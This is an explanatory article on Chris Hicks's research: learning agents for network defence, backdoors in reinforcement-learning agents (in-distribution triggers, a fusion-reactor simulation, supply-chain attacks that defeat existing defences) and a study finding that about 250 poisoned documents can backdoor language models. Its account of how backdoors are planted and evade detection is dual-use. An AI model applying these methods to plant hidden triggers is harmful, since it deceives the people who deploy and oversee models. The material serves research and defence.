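# Chris Hicks on data poisoning, backdoors and the security of AI systems

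## Chris Hicks and the use of learning agents to defend networks

Chris Hicks is a computer security researcher who works on software agents that learn to defend computer networks, and on the ways an attacker can corrupt a machine learning system through its training. With Vasilios Mavroudis, he has led the AI for Cyber Defence research centre (AICD) at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. In a biography for the institute's AI UK event, Hicks gives his title as theme lead for AI for Cyber Defence and says his long-term ambition is to "transform the science of computer security" through advances in AI. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, April 2026), which lists him as first author with a Turing affiliation, is the most recent dated record of his post.

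Hicks has published almost all of his work in this field with co-authors. It began with defensive agents and then turned to hidden backdoors in such agents, the subject of a 2024 talk at the Black Hat security conference. In a 2025 study, he and his co-authors found that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model.

### How models learn, and how an attacker can interfere

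Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program, known as the agent, receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that is high for good outcomes and low or negative for bad ones. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, which lets the agent handle situations it didn't encounter in training, if they resemble ones it did.

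Language models instead start with pretraining, the largest stage, in which they learn to predict text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. Post-training is all the training after pretraining that makes the model a safe and useful assistant.

An attacker can exploit any of these stages. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from. Often the aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be an odd phrase in a text or a small pattern in an image. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of tests containing the trigger in which the hidden behaviour appears. They also check that the model behaves normally without the trigger, because a backdoor that disrupts ordinary use is easy to spot.

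An organisation can be attacked through a model it did not train. Organisations routinely use models, datasets and components made by others, and an attack through any of these is a supply-chain attack.

### Network defence as a learning problem

Much of the research on defending computer networks with reinforcement learning consists of deciding how to represent a network in a form the method can use, whereas chess needs little adaptation. Hicks and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a "blue" agent defends a set of machines, a "red" agent attacks them, and "green" agents imitate ordinary users. The blue agent observes a list of numbers, for instance one bit per machine recording whether monitoring has detected an intrusion. Its actions are broad commands such as scanning a machine, blocking traffic or restoring a machine to a clean state.

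The designer then has to put a price on everything. In one illustrative scheme the agent loses 2 points when an attacker takes a machine and 1 point for restoring a machine, and gains 0.1 for leaving the network alone. Without some cost on restoring, an agent could keep the network spotless by wiping it constantly, to the despair of anyone trying to work on it. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which from step *t* onwards is

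$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

where *r* is the reward at each later step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much distant rewards count.

The mathematics behind this assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, a condition known as the Markov property. Real defenders never see the full state. They get alerts and logs, some of them wrong, and what happened five minutes ago may matter a good deal. This mismatch explains much of the drone result below.

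The case for learning a defence instead of writing one by hand is that attackers exploit the assumptions of a system's designers, and an agent that learns only from interaction does not inherit them. However, the agent must train in a simulator, because it learns by making mistakes that would be unacceptable on a working network, and it therefore inherits the simulator's assumptions.

The standard simulator, CybORG, comes from the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges, public competitions in which teams submit defensive agents to face scripted attackers. The first two challenges concerned enterprise networks. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the second, in which the defender protects 13 machines in three zones, receives a 52-bit observation and chooses from 145 actions, while the attacker works inward from the user machines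 to one operational server. The defender loses 0.1 points per turn for a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server and 10 for disruption of the operational server.

Hicks's group won the first challenge with an entry that combined two learned agents, each a specialist against one pattern of attack, and a separately trained component that chose between them. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Symes Thompson and colleagues, 2025) summarises this entry. The winners of the second challenge also used a learned policy, but they used expert knowledge of the game to shorten its list of actions.

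### The drone network

The third challenge was much harder for learning agents. Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023) used it as their test case in *Canaries and Whistles*. In the scenario, drones have to carry messages for people on the ground during disaster relief, but someone has compromised the manufacturer's supply chain and every drone has left the factory with dormant malware in its firmware. The defenders have no time to replace the drones and no easy way to clean them, so they can only try to keep messages flowing.

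The simulated swarm has 18 drones moving at random over a square of 100 by 100 units, each with a radio range of 30. At every step, each drone tries to send a message to another drone chosen at random, relayed through the swarm if necessary. Malware can activate on a drone at any step with a probability of 5 per cent. It removes the blue agent, takes full control of the drone, and then spreads to neighbours, floods the network with traffic, blocks connections or silently reads messages, switching between such behaviours at random.

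Each blue agent controls one drone and has five kinds of move:

- clear a low-level intruder off its own drone before the intruder can gain full control (works 90 per cent of the time)
- retake another drone, even a fully infected one (works 75 per cent of the time and uses up bandwidth along the route)
- block traffic from a given drone
- unblock it
- do nothing.

Three of these need a target, so the agent chooses from 56 actions in total. It can also broadcast 16 bits per step to the drones within range.

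The reward contains only penalties. The team loses a point for every message that the malware blocks or intercepts, that fails for lack of bandwidth, or that has no route to its destination. If the malware captures the whole swarm, the team also loses points for the remaining steps. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so the worst possible score is −9000 and a perfect one is 0. A perfect score is unattainable because some drones drift out of contact. Even with the malware switched off, the average score was −355.3.

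Hicks and colleagues averaged each approach over 1,000 episodes:

| Defence | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 expert and 11 learned agents | −1487.9 | 626.1 |
| 18 expert agents | −1577.7 | 800.4 |
| 18 learned agents, with broadcasts | −6745.3 | 945.4 |
| 18 learned agents, revised observation and reward | −6884.4 | 845.4 |
| Best script supplied with the challenge | −7396.8 | 599.0 |
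| 18 learned agents, standard set-up | −7617.8 | 651.3 |
| No defence | −8292.1 | 432.1 |

The learned agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common deep reinforcement learning method that improves the policy through small changes. After 25 million training steps in the standard set-up, they did worse than a one-line script that always removes intruders from its own drone.

The expert strategy is a set of hand-written rules. Every healthy drone broadcasts its identity number at each step, a signal called the canary. When malware takes over a drone, the blue agent disappears and the canary stops. Neighbours that heard the canary one step ago but no longer hear it treat the drone as infected. Usually they block it first, then retake it, then unblock it. They also broadcast the infected drone's number, a signal called the whistle, which other drones pass on through the swarm. If no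 neighbour needs repair, a drone clears intruders off itself, which accounts for just over 80 per cent of the expert agents' actions. The protocol uses 11 of the 16 available bits. In July 2023 the strategy ranked first on the challenge's provisional leaderboard, among 12 approaches from 8 teams.

The learned agents could not find something similar, mainly because they had no memory. Noticing that a canary has stopped requires comparing two moments, and the standard observation covers only the current one. An agent with that observation cannot tell that a neighbour has just gone silent, however long it trains. Having 18 agents learn at once made the problem harder, because each agent's surroundings keep shifting as the other 17 change, and a shared score gives little indication of whose action helped. The expert rules did not have these problems, and their designers had built them for this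 one game.

Hicks and colleagues made three changes. They removed the drones' positions from the observation and added the last action taken on each neighbour and a flag for whether that neighbour probably needs fixing. They removed the penalty for unroutable messages during training, because no defender can do anything about them. They also introduced a curriculum that began with one learner in a swarm of 17 experts and raised the number of learners step by step to 14, beyond which performance fell.

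The new observation clearly helped, although part of the improvement came from the expert protocol, which ran in the background and supplied the "needs fixing" flag. The cleaner reward's only benefit was a smaller spread in scores. It did not raise the average, which was −6884.4, compared with −6770.5 for agents trained with the original reward. Even with both changes, a swarm made up entirely of learners scored more than 5,000 points below the experts.

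How well the learned agents did depended on their teammates. The best team had 7 expert and 11 learned agents and beat the all-expert team by about 90 points, or 6 per cent. Over 1,000 episodes that is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably not just luck in the test episodes, though picking the best of many mixtures slightly inflates the result. This suggests that learned agents could make up most of the swarm without lowering the score, as long as enough experts remained.

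The malware in the challenge is also easier to defend against because it never forges a canary. An attacker who knew the protocol could keep broadcasting canaries from a captured drone. Hicks and colleagues expected attackers to turn the protocol against its users and left the problem for later work.

### What to reward

The drone experiment had shown how much the designer's inputs to training matter, and the group repeatedly studied one of them, the reward. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks first did so in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), where they added positive rewards to the usual penalties and tried a "curiosity" bonus for exploration. In 2026, Bates and colleagues called those results inconclusive.

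They later studied whether designers should write such elaborate rewards at all. Most simulators use dense rewards, which combine many separate penalties and incentives. A sparse reward might instead give +1 when no machine is compromised and nothing otherwise. To compare agents trained on different rewards, the group used a measure independent of all of them, the largest number of machines compromised at any moment within a step. Ordinary scoring uses only the state at the end of the step, so it misses a break-in that the defender has just cleaned up.

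In Yawning Titan, a simple simulator in which the machines were arranged in a line, agents given a sparse reward of +1 for a clean network and −1 for a wholly compromised one did much better than agents given an elaborate dense reward. Averaged over networks of 2 to 50 machines, they had 2.00 machines compromised, against 6.21 with the dense reward. Agents that received only the −1 did worse than both, with an average of 10.29. Total compromise becomes rare as a defender improves, so these agents seldom received the only signal they could learn from.

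An earlier version of the study, *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), found another exception. Dense rewards did better than sparse ones on networks of 10 or more machines when the defender moved first and had no decoys to place. A step could then end with a clean network only if the attacker stayed idle, which happened in about one step in ten, so the defender rarely received the sparse reward.

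On the more realistic CAGE 2 network, the result was closer and harder to interpret. The sparse positive reward reduced the average number of compromised machines from 1.41 to 1.29, and successful takeovers of enterprise machines with full privileges fell from 21.80 to 1.31 per episode. But attackers disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03, and in the worst 5 per cent of episodes the sparse agents did worse, with 3.11 machines compromised against 2.02. Bates and colleagues regard the sparse policy as better aligned with what a defender wants, though a defender whose priority is the operational server might disagree.

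### Networks that change size

A standard neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so a defensive agent trained on a computer network of ten machines no longer fits that network once an eleventh is connected. This nearly rules out such an agent for any real organisation, where laptops connect and disconnect all day.

Symes Thompson, Mavroudis, Hicks and colleagues got round this in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) by treating each machine as a separate object in a list of any length. They used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to relate the objects to one another. Agents trained on 10-machine networks scored 96.3 out of 100 on 20-machine networks, about the same as agents trained on the larger size, which scored 96.2. All the machines were of one generic type, which makes the task easier. Sandoval, Hicks and colleagues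 moved to the CAGE 2 network and represented it as a graph of machines and connections. Their agents also worked on networks of other sizes, as long as the division into subnetworks stayed the same.

Other groups still treat the problem as open. Dudman (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, observed that many agents would need retraining whenever a network changed shape, and proposed add-ons to avoid this. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (October 2026), which used test networks of up to 61 machines, lists moving from simulation to larger and more varied real networks as a central challenge.

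### Towards real infrastructure

In November 2025, Hicks and his co-authors gathered 25 specialists from universities, industry and government for a workshop on what makes a good training environment, which led to the April 2026 paper. In it, they argue that turning a defence problem into a learning task is a greater obstacle than choosing the learning algorithm. They warn about "magic" observations, such as direct information from the simulator about which machines are infected, and about attackers so predictable that a defender learns to beat only them. Both faults produce agents that excel in the simulator but fail outside it.

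There is little evidence from outside the simulator. The drone and reward papers received funding from the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One aim was to move an agent from a simulator to a test system of virtual machines and real hardware, and Hicks and colleagues cite a report that this had some success after a great deal of engineering. In an account of its own work, Frazer-Nash (2025), the contractor that led the programme's concepts research, describes a demonstration on a representative military industrial control system and calls it a world first.

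The Turing has since turned to critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water. In June 2025 it was hiring, under the title *Research Associate, AI for Critical Infrastructure Cyber Security* (2025), for people to build simulations in which to train and test autonomous defences. By August 2026 the emphasis had shifted, and it was recruiting for a programme, "building on the successes" of AICD, that includes agents driven by large language models. These agents would harden old industrial control systems that operators cannot patch without risking a shutdown or the loss of a safety certificate. The plans also include virtual replicas of such systems and competitions between attacking and defending AI. The 2026 advertisement does not name the programme's leader.

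Defenders built on language models differ from the agents in the drone swarm because they start with everything they learned from their pretraining data. As recently as April 2026, Hicks and colleagues described one advantage of reinforcement learning as its agents' ability to learn a goal purely from their environment, with no prior human knowledge.

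## Backdoors in reinforcement learning agents: the 2024 Black Hat talk

An organisation that lets a learned policy defend its network depends on whoever trained that policy. Hicks's group addressed this risk in "Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents", a talk at Black Hat USA in Las Vegas in August 2024. The four speakers were Vasilios Mavroudis and Hicks from the Turing; Jamie Gawith, an electrical engineer at the University of Bath with a background in nuclear fusion; and Sañyam Vyas, a doctoral student at Cardiff University. Black Hat's speaker page, *Chris Hicks* (2024), does not specify which part of the talk was his, and tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024* lists him last.

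Only Mavroudis and Gawith took part in a preview interview, ITSPmagazine's *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). In it, Mavroudis said the group began examining the security of its own agents because a model that defends a network becomes another target.

### Why testing misses a backdoor

The talk's argument starts from the large amount of computing needed to train a capable agent, which leads many users to pay someone else to do it or download a finished agent from a public site such as Hugging Face. According to the speakers' abstract in Thinkst's *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), users typically assume these agents are benign.

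A neural policy is hard to check for backdoors. A careful auditor can find a backdoor in ordinary software by reading the source code, but a neural policy consists of numbers, and nobody knows what each neuron contributes. Mavroudis told ITSPmagazine that people know such an agent works only from testing it.

A backdoor survives testing because the agent behaves normally unless it sees a trigger. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) consider an attacker, such as a malicious employee, who can tamper with the training environment and the rewards. For most of its training, the agent learns its task properly. Occasionally, the attacker inserts the trigger and rewards the agent for doing something harmful. The training algorithm reinforces whatever earns reward, so the network learns both the task and the harmful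 response to the trigger.

A backdoor need not make the agent much worse at its ordinary task, because it can take up a tiny part of the training. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2020) needed to poison as little as 0.025 per cent of the training data. The trigger never appears when the buyer tests the agent, so the agent behaves and scores as it should. The harmful behaviour begins only when the attacker produces the trigger after deployment.

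In symbols, let *J* be the expected total reward, π a clean policy and π̃ a backdoored one, *E* the normal environment and *Ẽ* the same environment with the trigger in it. The attacker wants

$$J(\tilde{\pi}, E) \approx J(\pi, E) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\tilde{\pi}, \tilde{E}) \ll J(\pi, E)$$

and a test in *E* measures only the first of these. Looking at single moves does not help much either. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but an agent usually has several reasonable actions at each step, so one odd choice proves little.

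### Triggers that look ordinary

Most early research used triggers that were plainly out of place. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock tiles out of a wall, a standard trigger was a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the top left corner of the screen, unlike anything else in the game. Mavroudis said in the interview that such obvious triggers had been weak evidence of how serious the threat was.

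Vyas and colleagues replaced the square with a missing tile. Tiles regularly disappear in Breakout, but the game's mechanics make this particular gap practically impossible. They call this an in-distribution trigger, meaning one that falls within the range of the agent's expected observations, almost never occurs by itself, and can be produced deliberately by an attacker. On a road, a sticker on a stop sign would be an out-of-place trigger, while an unusual combination of ordinary traffic lights and road markings would be an in-distribution one. For an agent that reads sensors, the trigger might be one particular value.

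Vyas and colleagues credit the idea to a 2021 paper by Ashcraft and Karra, whose test game they also borrowed. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025), a later study of four environments, found that subtle, in-distribution triggers can take more effort to implement and are harder for a model to learn, but that basic data poisoning is still enough to plant them.

### The fusion reactor demonstration

The speakers demonstrated backdoors in simpler settings first and then in a simulation of KSTAR (Korea Superconducting Tokamak Advanced Research), an experimental fusion reactor. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Gawith explained in the interview that learned agents suit this job because nobody can write a rule for every case. The fuel has to reach more than 100 million degrees and is constantly liable to escape. Dozens of sensors, perhaps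 as many as a hundred, track its position, temperature and density, and the controller must keep adjusting the magnetic coils, the heating and the fuel supply.

If the controller loses control of the plasma, the plasma hits the nearest part of the reactor and melts it. There is no risk of a fission-style meltdown, but Gawith said that the real machines cost more than a billion dollars, pounds or euros and that such an accident could shut one down for months or years, or permanently.

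A simulation can show that a plasma controller can do its normal job while carrying a backdoor, and that the trigger produces commands that destroy the simulated plasma. An attacker would also have to get the trigger into a real reactor's sensor readings and the commands past its other safeguards, and a simulation alone doesn't establish whether that is possible. The realism of the simulated damage depends on the plasma model, which is probably least reliable in the extreme conditions an attacker would want to cause. The abstract contains no measurements from the KSTAR simulation, so the demonstration is better evidence that the attack is conceivable than of how likely or damaging it would be.

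### Why cleaning the input fails

The speakers also promised a way to detect backdoors while an agent is running, early enough for an operator to step in. The 2024 paper, on which Hicks is the second of three authors, describes such a method. The programme that paid for the drone work also funded this research.

Its starting point was a defence that Bharti and colleagues had published in 2022, which cleans each observation before the agent sees it. The defender records many observations from normal play and works out the main directions in which they vary. With those directions as the columns of a matrix *U*, the defence replaces each new observation *s* with its projection *UUᵀs*, which keeps only the kinds of variation that occur in normal play. If an attacker adds a trigger β, the agent receives

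$$UU^{\top}(s + \beta) = UU^{\top}s + UU^{\top}\beta$$

and the last term vanishes when β looks like nothing in normal play. This works for the white square. It does not work for the missing tile, because missing tiles are part of normal play and the projection keeps them.

The Breakout experiment confirmed this. After cleaning, the agent facing the white square scored better than in the clean game, while the agent facing the missing tile did not improve. Keeping more directions made little difference, apart from a small gain above 25,000. Cleaning also took several days, longer than it took to train the agent.

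### Watching the network's activations

Vyas and colleagues then turned to the activations of the agent's neural network, the numbers its neurons produce at each step. Even a trigger that looks ordinary on the screen has to affect the network somehow to cause the harmful action, and that effect might be visible in the activations.

They tested this in a different game, a small grid world in which the agent must cross a river of lava through a gap to reach a goal. The layout changes every time but always includes an extra row of three lava squares. The trigger is a cross formed by the extra squares and the river, and when the backdoored agent sees it, it walks into the lava. Over 1,000 episodes without the trigger, the backdoored agent and a clean one both succeeded about 95 per cent of the time.

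The agent's decision-making network had 256 neurons. Vyas and colleagues compared the neurons' activations when the goal was in view with those when the trigger was in view, and found statistically significant differences in many of the neurons. This was a demanding comparison because training had attached a similar reward to the goal and the trigger.

The detector records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron. In the best version, the range leaves out the lowest and highest 2 per cent of values. During use, the detector counts how many activations fall outside their ranges and raises an alarm if the count passes a threshold. It needs no examples of the trigger and very little computing. An alarm could start a fallback, such as handing a car back to its driver.

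This version caught 92 per cent of the episodes that contained the trigger and raised a false alarm in 3 per cent of those that did not. That is a good result for a method that needs so few resources, but the false alarms are a bigger problem than the 3 per cent rate suggests. If an attacker used the trigger in one episode out of every 1,000, the detector would raise about 33 false alarms for each attack it caught, and a driver or reactor operator might soon stop paying attention to it.

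Some of the performance also depends on hindsight, because Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of ranges with 80 thresholds each and reported the best. Picking the best requires episodes with the trigger, which a real defender lacks, though a defender could still use clean play to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms. The scores are for whole episodes, so they don't show how often the alarm would come before the agent reached the lava. The experiment covered one trigger in one game, and the attacker did not try to keep the activations looking normal.

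### Where a backdoor can enter

The detector paper assumed an attacker with a lot of power, including control of the training environment and the reward. The group's next paper, *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025), argues that most research on these backdoors assumes too much access and so misses easier routes. It follows an agent from the code or model that a team downloads, through the software libraries they add, to the packaged file they run. Hicks is the third of the paper's five authors. It appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026.

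They built two attacks for the weak points they found. TrojanentRL hides in a third-party software component that the victim uses for training, so the attacker never touches the victim's own code. Every agent trained with that component inherits the backdoor. InfrectroRL alters a finished model before it reaches the user, for instance through a copy uploaded under a similar name. It needs no training data and only minutes of computing. Similar attacks already happen to ordinary software, and Vyas and colleagues cite a malicious package that replaced a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

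They tested both attacks on six Atari games (Pong, Breakout, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Beam Rider) against TrojDRL and a newer attack that also needs access to the training process. These are averages over the six games:

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Share of normal score kept without the trigger | Attack success rate | Score lost with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Victim's training process | 89% | 64% | 80% |
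| Newer training-time attack | Victim's training process | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| TrojanentRL | One software component | 92% | 63% | 80% |
| InfrectroRL | The finished model | 94% | 99.9% | 91% |

The success rate is the share of actions that match the attacker's choice while the trigger is present. TrojanentRL exceeded 96 per cent in three games but stayed below 32 per cent in the other three. InfrectroRL passed 99 per cent in every game. However, its agents kept only 85 per cent of the normal score in Qbert and 87 per cent in Seaquest, which a user with a trustworthy score for comparison might notice.

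Vyas and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much InfrectroRL can change the ordinary score of an agent whose network has a single hidden layer. One term of the limit is divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on distant rewards. At a typical γ of 0.99, this multiplies the term by 10,000, so for long games the measured scores are better evidence than the proof.

Vyas and colleagues tested two of the best existing defences, BIRD and SHINE, in three of the games. Both worked on agents with the TrojDRL backdoor, but failed against InfrectroRL. In Breakout, the TrojDRL agents scored an average of 330 after treatment with SHINE and 275 with BIRD, while the InfrectroRL agents averaged only 5 with SHINE and 17 with BIRD.

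For TrojanentRL they argue, without testing it, that these defences fail because retraining the agent with the same corrupted component plants the backdoor again. That is true if the defender reuses the same software, but a defender who retrained with a clean copy of the component would avoid this.

They advise verifying the software that goes into an agent, recording where each model came from, and watching the agent for anomalies while it runs. They consider activations a more promising place to look than inputs. However, the defence tests cover only BIRD and SHINE, so it is unclear whether the 2024 detector would catch the new attacks.

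### How little access is enough

Other groups have also questioned how much access an attacker needs. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) pointed out that earlier attacks let the attacker set rewards far outside the range the environment could produce, and that these attacks fail when rewards must stay within realistic limits. They agree with Hicks and his co-authors that the older literature assumed an unrealistic attacker. Both groups also conclude that better attacks exist, so their criticism of the older work does not mean that users are safe.

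In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that doesn't require control of the rewards. The attacker develops a simulator and changes how the simulated world behaves, which plants a backdoor in agents that other people train in it.

*Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2026 conference paper, assumes an attacker with even less access. The attacker only supplies a policy that takes part in the victim's training. It acts through legitimate moves, and the attacker never sees inside the victim's system. With 3 per cent of the data corrupted, the attack reached a peak success rate above 90 per cent and cut the victim's returns by 80 per cent. That share is 120 times the 0.025 per cent that TrojDRL needed. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that an attacker with less access may have to corrupt more data.

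Vyas's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes an attack that happens even later, when the agent is already running after clean training. The attack uses hardware faults to change the model in the computer's memory.

The simulator attack matters most for Hicks's own field, where agents often train in simulators that other people built. The group has not yet tested whether these backdoors carry over to such agents. Vyas evaluated the attacks and the detector only on Atari games and grid worlds, and left network defence for future research.

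## The 2025 study of how many poisoned documents a language model needs

An attacker can tamper with a language model's training data more easily than a game-playing agent's, because almost anyone can write or edit the web pages the language model learns from. Researchers did not know how much text an attacker would have to plant. Most expressed the amount as a poison rate, a share of all the training data.

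In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let their attacker control 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They considered this share realistic because an earlier estimate suggested that attackers could alter at least 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training dataset.

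If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, large models are better protected than small ones, because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 study. But Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so they could not tell whether an attacker needs a fixed share or a fixed number of documents.

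In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by keeping the number fixed while the data grew. The 13 authors came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the Oxford authors, announced the result on 9 October 2025.

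Hicks was one of four senior advisors, and the paper's statement of contributions does not credit him with any particular experiment. Ed Chapman, another Turing researcher, and Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute and Oxford designed and ran the experiments that led to the core hypothesis. Javier Rando ran the main pretraining experiments, and Alexandra Souly ran most of the smaller ones. Mavroudis and three other Turing colleagues helped with the design and ran several experiments in the appendices.

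### The main experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Each model received about 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models and described the error of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens as

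$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *E* is the error that no model can avoid and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so for a given budget a larger *N* means a smaller *D*. The lowest error came from increasing both in about equal proportion. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, a ratio of 20, and researchers now call datasets of this relative size "Chinchilla-optimal".

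The attacker in the study could add documents to the training data but had no other control over training. The backdoor, which Zhang and colleagues had also tested, made the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a stretch of random tokens.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome, but researchers can measure it in a model that has only been pretrained. At that stage, they could not measure a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, because a model without safety training will often continue harmful text anyway.

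The measure was perplexity, which indicates how improbable a piece of text is, token by token. For a text of *T* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

where *p*ₜ is the probability that a language model gives to token *t* after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity above 100 means that the typical token had a probability below 1 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues counted any such response as gibberish. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They regarded an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

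The group planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Testing each number with four model sizes gave 12 configurations. Training the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text gave another 12. They trained each configuration three times from different random starting points, which made 72 models.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them had 420,000 tokens. The table shows this as a share of the training data. The increases in perplexity are approximate values at or near the end of training, taken from the curves Anthropic published with the study.

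| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Increase with 250 documents | Increase with 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 | 355–460 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 | 355–460 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 | 355–460 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 | 355–460 |

With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for the four model sizes overlap for almost all of training. With 250, the curves separate, and the smallest model ends with an effect about half as strong as the others. If the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned documents, the smallest model would have shown the strongest effect, because it had the highest poison rate, about 22 times that of the largest.

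The smallest model probably ran out of poisoned documents while it was still learning the backdoor. Its output broke down only after it had seen roughly 150 to 250 of them, while the 7 billion and 13 billion parameter models needed about 100 to 125. The figure of 250 is the smaller of the two numbers that worked, not a precise minimum, and the larger models might have needed little more than half as many.

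### Why more clean data made so little difference

In the main comparison, larger models were trained on larger datasets. The additional clean text might dilute the poison considerably, while larger models make up for it by learning faster from each example. There is some evidence that larger models do learn faster. Bowen and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of harmful data.

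The runs with half and double the data help separate the two effects, because they change the amount of clean text without changing the model's size. The 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models each began to produce gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents, whether they trained on half the normal amount of data, the normal amount or double. Diluting the poison with more clean text therefore seems to do little by itself to weaken the attack, at least over a fourfold range of data.

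The older results are also roughly consistent with a fixed number of poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor clearly worked at poisoning rates of 0.001 per cent and above, and 0.001 per cent of their dataset was 1 million tokens. The next lower rate they tried was equivalent to 100,000 tokens. In the 2025 study, 168,000 poisoned tokens (100 documents) were too few and 420,000 were enough, so its threshold falls in the same range. The comparison is loose, because Zhang and colleagues used different documents and measured the effect after post-training.

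Developers today train on far more text per parameter than either study used. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected figures for 257 models and found a median of 1,040 among standard models with 1 to 10 billion parameters.

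At that ratio, a model with 7 billion parameters would read about 7.3 trillion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents would make up less than 0.00001 per cent of them. The lowest rate at which Souly and colleagues showed the attack working was about 28 times higher. Their direct test of dilution covered only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, so applying the result to a typical current model is a long extrapolation, although the results show no sign that the trend stops.

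### A different behaviour in Pythia

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, since it only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger, which requires it to keep writing coherently. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had published checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points during training. The group could resume training from a checkpoint with poisoned data instead of starting from scratch each time.

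The researchers varied the poison rate between 0.1 and 5 per cent, starting halfway through Pythia's original training. The attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, regardless of their share of the data.

The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a large part of each batch. A batch is a group of examples that the model processes together before each update to its parameters. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates containing poison, and that packing many poisoned examples into one update wastes some of them. A real attacker's documents would probably be thinly scattered, so this matters little in practice.

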